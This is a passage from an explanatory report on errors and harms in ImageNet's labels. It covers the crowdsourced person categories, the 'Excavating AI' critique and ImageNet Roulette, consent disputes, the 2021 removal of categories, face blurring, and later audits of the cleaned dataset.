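The 99.7 percent figure is therefore best understood as the rate at which a second set of people accepted the first set's answers. ReImageNet's 88 percent is a better estimate of how many labels are right, but because its results differ from ReaL's, the true error rate could plausibly be from about 6 to 16 percent.

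### Where the wrong labels came from

Volkov and colleagues attribute ImageNet's labeling problems largely to "minimally trained crowd workers". The workers did make obvious mistakes. One picture of a suspension bridge is labeled "pier", though people can tell the two apart without training. Volkov and colleagues also cite research in which one expert's label was better than the average of ten crowd labels for fine distinctions.

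A wrong label could get into the dataset only if a search engine returned the wrong picture and the workers then accepted it. Workers were almost certain to accept wrong pictures of the sidewinder, because the team had asked non-experts to recognize a snake at a glance. The categories "laptop computer" and "notebook computer" would overlap even if the workers answered every question correctly.

No study has divided the errors among these causes. In ReImageNet's counts, 4,150 of the 6,036 wrongly labeled images (69 percent) fit another category on the list. Workers might have caught many of these if the screen had offered several labels and they could tell the categories apart. The other 31 percent fit no category on the list, and workers should have answered "no" to the original question.

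Better training alone would not have made the labels reliable. Volkov and colleagues expected trained annotators and guidelines based on earlier research to produce reliable labels, but they write that neither assumption held. They had to revise the guidelines and definitions repeatedly as new problem cases came up. In an earlier test on difficult images where the AI model GPT-4o disagreed with their trained annotators, the annotators adopted its answer about half the time.

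## Labeling people: the critique and the repairs

### Where the person categories came from

The team labeled people with the same procedure it used for animals and objects. WordNet includes nouns for people, and about 2,830 of these had pictures in the fall 2011 version of ImageNet. These person categories held about 1.18 million images, or 8.3 percent of the dataset. Many were for jobs and hobbies, such as "cheerleader" and "hairdresser". Others were for race, nationality, religion, finances or character, including "debtor", "snob" and "kleptomaniac". According to Crawford and Paglen, the largest person category was "gal", with 1,664 pictures, just ahead of "grandfather".

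The word "snob" came from WordNet, and search engines returned photographs that had appeared with it on the web. Workers then answered yes or no to whether each photograph showed a snob. The main test of whether a photograph could show a snob at all was agreement among enough workers that a particular one did.

In 2009, the team tried to remove offensive words by dropping every synset whose WordNet definition contained "offensive", "derogatory", "pejorative" or "slur". This worked only where WordNet's compilers had included one of those terms. In a 2020 paper with the same title as their 2019 statement, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that racial and sexual slurs got through.

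### Why the votes let these labels through

Nobody can tell from an ordinary photograph whether someone is in debt, so workers should have disagreed about which pictures showed a "debtor", and the pictures should have been rejected. Yang and colleagues think the voting did reject many such pictures, but that there were so many candidates that some still passed. A category stayed in ImageNet as long as some of its pictures passed. An average category had about 7,300 checked candidates, so a pass rate of 2 percent would have left 146 pictures.

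Yang and colleagues add that people tend to say yes when asked whether a picture shows a particular thing, and that search engines return the most distinctive pictures for a word. They give the example of "Bahamian", a category in which most of the pictures showed traditional costume, although people from the Bahamas wear it only on special occasions. In the 2019 statement, they attributed this partly to the voting, because workers had reached consensus only on the most distinctive pictures.

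Something similar probably happened with words for character, though this is inferred from how the task worked, not from the votes on any particular picture. One photograph labeled "snob" shows a pregnant woman asleep in an airplane seat. Workers could not have known her character, so they could only compare her with their own idea of a snob or assume that the search engine had returned the picture for a reason. If most workers had the same idea or made the same assumption, the picture got its majority. The confidence table was no safeguard against a mistake that most workers shared. Careless clicking may explain other labels.

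An experiment by Yang and colleagues fits this explanation. They trained a program on 143 inoffensive person categories with at least 1,000 pictures each, then tested it on other pictures from the same categories. It was right 64 percent of the time for categories that people find easy to picture and 53 percent of the time for the rest, compared with less than 1 percent for random guessing. So the pictures filed under a hard-to-picture word often shared something visible, even if it was not what the word means. For "ancient", defined as a person who lived in ancient times, the program was right 89 percent of the time. The search had returned many pictures of ancient artifacts, and workers had approved some of them, apparently without reading the definition.

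### The argument of "Excavating AI"

Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI, and the artist Trevor Paglen published "Excavating AI" in September 2019, alongside an exhibition of training images in Milan. They argue that political judgments enter a dataset at the level of the taxonomy, the categories and the individual labeled images.

The taxonomy is the hierarchy that ImageNet took from WordNet. Its "adult body" category contained only "adult male body" and "adult female body". It placed an outdated term for intersex people under "bisexual", which was under "sensualist". Crawford and Paglen compare this placement to the Library of Congress, which until 1972 shelved books on gay and lesbian subjects under "Abnormal Sexual Relations, Including Sexual Crimes".

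They object that ImageNet treated all nouns alike, as labels to fill with pictures, even though nouns differ in how concrete and how judgmental they are. "Apple" names a visible thing, "health" is more abstract, and "loser" is an insult. ImageNet even had separate categories for "assistant professor" and "associate professor", although a promotion doesn't change how a person looks.

Crawford and Paglen found the label "kleptomaniac" on a photo of a young woman on a beach towel and "Bolshevik" on a doctored picture of Barack Obama in a Nazi uniform. They connect such labels to physiognomy, the discredited practice of reading character from faces. They also object that the ImageNet team took people's selfies and vacation photos from the web without their knowledge.

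Crawford and Paglen write that there is "no easy technical 'fix'" for the problem, such as deleting offensive terms or balancing skin tones, because someone still has to decide what the pictures mean, and no one can do that from a neutral position. They also have doubts about taking datasets offline, because copies remain in use while researchers lose the chance to study where a system's biases came from.

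The argument is strongest for words like "snob". An expert could correct the label when workers mistook one snake for another, but no expert can tell from a photograph who is a snob. The argument is weaker as a case against every label for a person, since a photograph can show that someone is skiing. Crawford and Paglen also list "corn" among the concepts that datasets wrongly treat as fixed and universal. Because this objection applies to "corn" as well as "kleptomaniac", it does not help anyone decide which labels to remove.

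### ImageNet Roulette

Crawford and Paglen also released ImageNet Roulette, a website that let people try the person categories on themselves. When a user uploaded a photograph, the software detected any faces and passed each one to a classifier that Paglen's studio had trained only on ImageNet's person categories. The site returned the photograph with a box around each face and a label. If the software found no face, the classifier labeled the whole picture.

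The site went viral in September 2019. Barber (2019), in *The Viral App That Labels You Isn't Quite What You Think*, reports that the classifier used 2,395 categories and labeled him a "psycholinguist" and a nobody. Ruiz (2019), in *Leading online database to remove 600,000 images after art project*, reports that white users mostly got labels that were wrong but harmless, while people of color reported getting racist slurs. One Black user wrote that whatever picture he uploaded, he got only words for Black people, although the available labels also included "doctor" and "parent".

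This classifier was built as a demonstration, and no company or agency was known to be using it. Ruiz says the users were classified by "ImageNet technology", but ImageNet is a collection of pictures. The classifier could output only the person categories, so it assigned one of them to every face, however little the picture showed. Paglen, in *ImageNet Roulette*, calls the project "a provocation". It is good evidence of what a program could learn from the person categories, but not of what programs in use at the time had learned.

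The ImageNet team's main reply was that researchers rarely used the pictures of people. Most worked with ImageNet-1K, the contest subset, which has only three person categories: "scuba diver", "bridegroom" and "baseball player". Crawford and Paglen write that it left out the "Person" category altogether, which is slightly wrong but supports the team's point. Barber adds that models in real-world use were typically trained on this subset.

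The team also said that it had started its review on September 1, 2018, a year before the essay appeared. It disabled downloads of the full dataset in January 2019 and submitted a paper on the problem in August. The essay and the website therefore could not have caused the review. The publicity may have affected when the team announced it, since the team released its statement on September 17, 2019, five days after the Milan exhibition opened. Until then, few outsiders seem to have known about the review. Chris Dulhanty, a graduate student who studied bias in ImageNet, told Barber that he had asked for the data earlier that year, got no answer and assumed the site had technical problems.

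Crawford and Paglen welcomed the announcement as a first step and took Roulette offline after September 27. Paglen told Barber that he was struck by how long the problem had lasted, and that the people who built such datasets didn't seem to know what was in them.

### The faces in the exhibition

Michael Lyons, a professor at Ritsumeikan University in Japan, accused Crawford and Paglen of breaking their own rule on consent. He co-authored JAFFE, a set of 213 photographs in which ten Japanese women pose facial expressions. The women had agreed to let their pictures be used in non-commercial scientific research. In *Excavating "Excavating AI"*, Lyons (2020) objects that Crawford and Paglen showed the pictures in Milan and at a Prada fashion event in Paris without asking the women or the researchers.

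Photographs of the exhibitions taken by visitors and the press then spread online. Lyons found one for sale at Getty Images that clearly showed the face of a JAFFE volunteer, who was "shocked and dismayed" when he told her. Crawford had said in an interview that people who recognized themselves could have their pictures removed. Lyons replies that consent is meaningless unless it is obtained beforehand. The Prada foundation defended the exhibition as non-commercial scientific research, but the show sold tickets and a catalogue, which makes that defense hard to accept.

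Lyons also disputes the essay's account of JAFFE, its main example of how a training set is put together. He explains in *"Excavating AI" Re-excavated* (2021) that his team made the pictures in 1996 to test a model of human perception, not to train software. Sixty observers rated every picture on several emotions, so the dataset did not reduce each face to one label, although the essay implies that it did.

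Lyons has a personal stake, which he discloses, but his point about consent is sound. It weakens Crawford and Paglen's credibility as critics more than their case against ImageNet. Lyons himself calls some of ImageNet's labels for people "bizarre and demeaning" and says he sympathizes with the essay's aims. The JAFFE volunteers had agreed to some use of their pictures, but nobody asked the people in ImageNet for permission.

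### Removing the categories

In the first step of the repair that Yang and colleagues describe in their 2020 paper, twelve graduate students from four countries read each person category's name and definition and marked it offensive, sensitive or safe. "Offensive" was for slurs and profanity. "Sensitive" was for words that could hurt someone if misapplied, including those for religion, nationality or sexual orientation, and negative ones such as "thief". The students had instructions to mark a word unsafe when in doubt. They marked 1,593 of the 2,832 categories unsafe, which Ruiz breaks down into 438 offensive and 1,155 sensitive.

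MTurk workers then rated the other 1,239 for imageability, or how easily a word brings a picture to mind, from 1 (very hard) to 5 (very easy). To catch careless workers, the team included 20 words with obvious answers, such as "skier" (5) and "agnostic" (1). It discarded all of a worker's ratings if their typical error on these words (the square root of the average squared error) was 2 or more. A worker who answered 3 every time would have failed, because each answer would have been off by exactly 2.

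The number of ratings varied with the word, as the number of votes had in the original labeling. The team stopped collecting them once three new ratings in a row fell within one standard deviation of the average of the earlier ones. This took 8.8 ratings on average. "Hobbyist" scored 1.20, "bookworm" 3.77 and "rock star" 4.86. The team set the cutoff at 4:

| Step | Categories | Images |
|---|---|---|
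| Original person categories | 2,832 | 1,177,284 |
| Marked unsafe by the students | −1,593 | −600,040 |
| Rated below 4 for imageability | −1,081 | −443,547 |
| Remaining | 158 | 133,697 |

Other sources give slightly different counts. Crawford and Paglen count 2,833 original categories, perhaps because they include "person" itself. According to the 2019 statement, workers rated 2,394 categories, and 219 scored above 4. These 2,394 included 1,155 sensitive categories as well as the 1,239 safe ones, so about 60 of the removed categories were easy to picture but sensitive.

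The cleaned dataset came out in early 2021. The release note from ImageNet (2021) gives the number of removed categories as 2,702, but the table's figures add up to 2,674. The smaller number matches the copy on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and AI models. That copy has 19,167 categories, 2,674 fewer than before the cleaning.

Yang and colleagues point out a weakness in their own imageability test. "Daughter" scored a perfect 5.0 because people can easily picture a daughter, but a photograph of a woman does not show whose daughter she is. The workers rated whether a word calls up a picture, but the dataset needed ratings of whether a picture can show that the word applies. A stereotype could also raise a word's score by making the word easier to picture.

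Yang and colleagues also had workers judge the apparent gender, skin color and age of people in 13,900 of the remaining images, drawn from 139 of the 158 categories. Women were underrepresented overall. On average, workers marked 6.2 percent of a category's images as showing dark skin, but for "rapper" they marked 66.4 percent. The team decided not to publish the judgments on individual images, because a wrong one could distress the person shown. It proposed a web tool that would remove images of overrepresented groups on request. The 2021 release note does not mention the tool.

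### Testing the repair

Crawford later examined the cleaned dataset with Alexandra Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at Hugging Face. They found that 25,593 images from 1,424 of the original labels were still there under other labels (Luccioni and Crawford 2024, *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*). Many pictures were in more than one category, so deleting a category did not delete every copy. Some of the remaining labels were harmless, such as "singer" for a picture once also labeled "songstress". But pictures from "cover girl" remained under "G-string", and pictures from "lover" remained under "bosom". These images equal about 2.5 percent of the roughly one million images the team removed, so the deletion mostly worked.

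The 158 remaining categories had problems too. "Friend" and "stranger" depend on who is looking, and every picture of a "president" showed an American president who had since left office. "Sleeper" included people photographed asleep on trains and in bed, apparently without their knowledge. The students' safety check covered only words and definitions, so it could not have caught an intrusive photograph filed under an inoffensive word like "sleeper", though Luccioni and Crawford present such pictures as a failure of that check.

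More seriously, few developers used the cleaned version. Luccioni and Crawford looked at 65 models trained on the full dataset, all from a popular library of image-recognition models, and only one had used the 2021 version. Most of the models were older than that version, but 19 of the 20 trained after its release had also used older data. Of the 65 models, 62 had used the fall 2011 version or a company's own copy of it, with the original person categories.

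This weakens the team's reply that hardly anyone used the pictures of people. That was a fair description of research in the 2010s, but developers later used the full dataset for the first stage of training large models. They often retrain such a model on a narrower set of labels, after which it no longer applies labels such as "snob" to people. Luccioni and Crawford's survey does not address whether the retrained model keeps some trace of the old labels. They also could not count commercial systems.

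### People in the other categories

Removing person categories does not remove the people who appear in pictures of other things. In *Large Datasets*, Prabhu and Birhane (2020) ran face-analysis programs on ImageNet-1K and found people in 83,436 images. They then hand-searched the categories where software had flagged the most nudity, such as "bikini", "miniskirt" and "brassiere", and found 62 images that were pornographic, exposed people's genitals, or looked like voyeurs' photographs, including some taken up women's skirts. Using a reverse image search, which finds other copies of a picture or face online, they could identify some of the women by name, including teachers, medical professionals and professors.

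Prabhu and Birhane argue that explicit instructions to the MTurk workers could have kept such pictures out. This is plausible for nudity, which a worker can see. The original instructions were to accept any picture that contained the object, and a photograph taken up a woman's skirt does contain a miniskirt, so a worker who clicked on it was following the instructions. Instructions could not have ensured consent, because a worker cannot see whether the person in a picture agreed to its use. A Creative Commons license does not establish consent either, because, as Prabhu and Birhane point out, it covers copyright and not privacy.

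The ImageNet team responded to the privacy problem by blurring faces. Yang, Yau and colleagues (2021), in *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, first ran Amazon's face-detection software on all 1,431,093 contest images. MTurk workers then corrected the results, removing boxes around the faces of gorillas and dogs and adding boxes around human faces the software had missed. The corrected results included 562,626 faces in 243,198 images, 17 percent of all the contest images. That is almost three times as many images as Prabhu and Birhane had found, most likely because the detection methods differed.

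When the researchers trained and tested 15 programs on images with blurred faces, average accuracy fell only from 70.0 to 69.4 percent. Blurring offers limited protection, though, because people can sometimes recognize a person from clothing or height. In VentureBeat's *ImageNet creators find blurring faces for privacy has a minimal impact*, the team said it planned to replace the original contest images with the blurred ones. Three years later, Luccioni and Crawford found the blurred version on the ImageNet website alongside the earlier versions.

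Researchers still label people in photographs, now in much larger collections. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) covers a dataset of about 400 million captioned pictures from the web. To label race and ethnicity, the project first selected pictures by keywords in their captions, much as ImageNet had relied on search engines. It acknowledges that no set of race categories can be objectively valid. Its labeling question includes the answer "cannot tell", an option that ImageNet's basic screen did not give workers.
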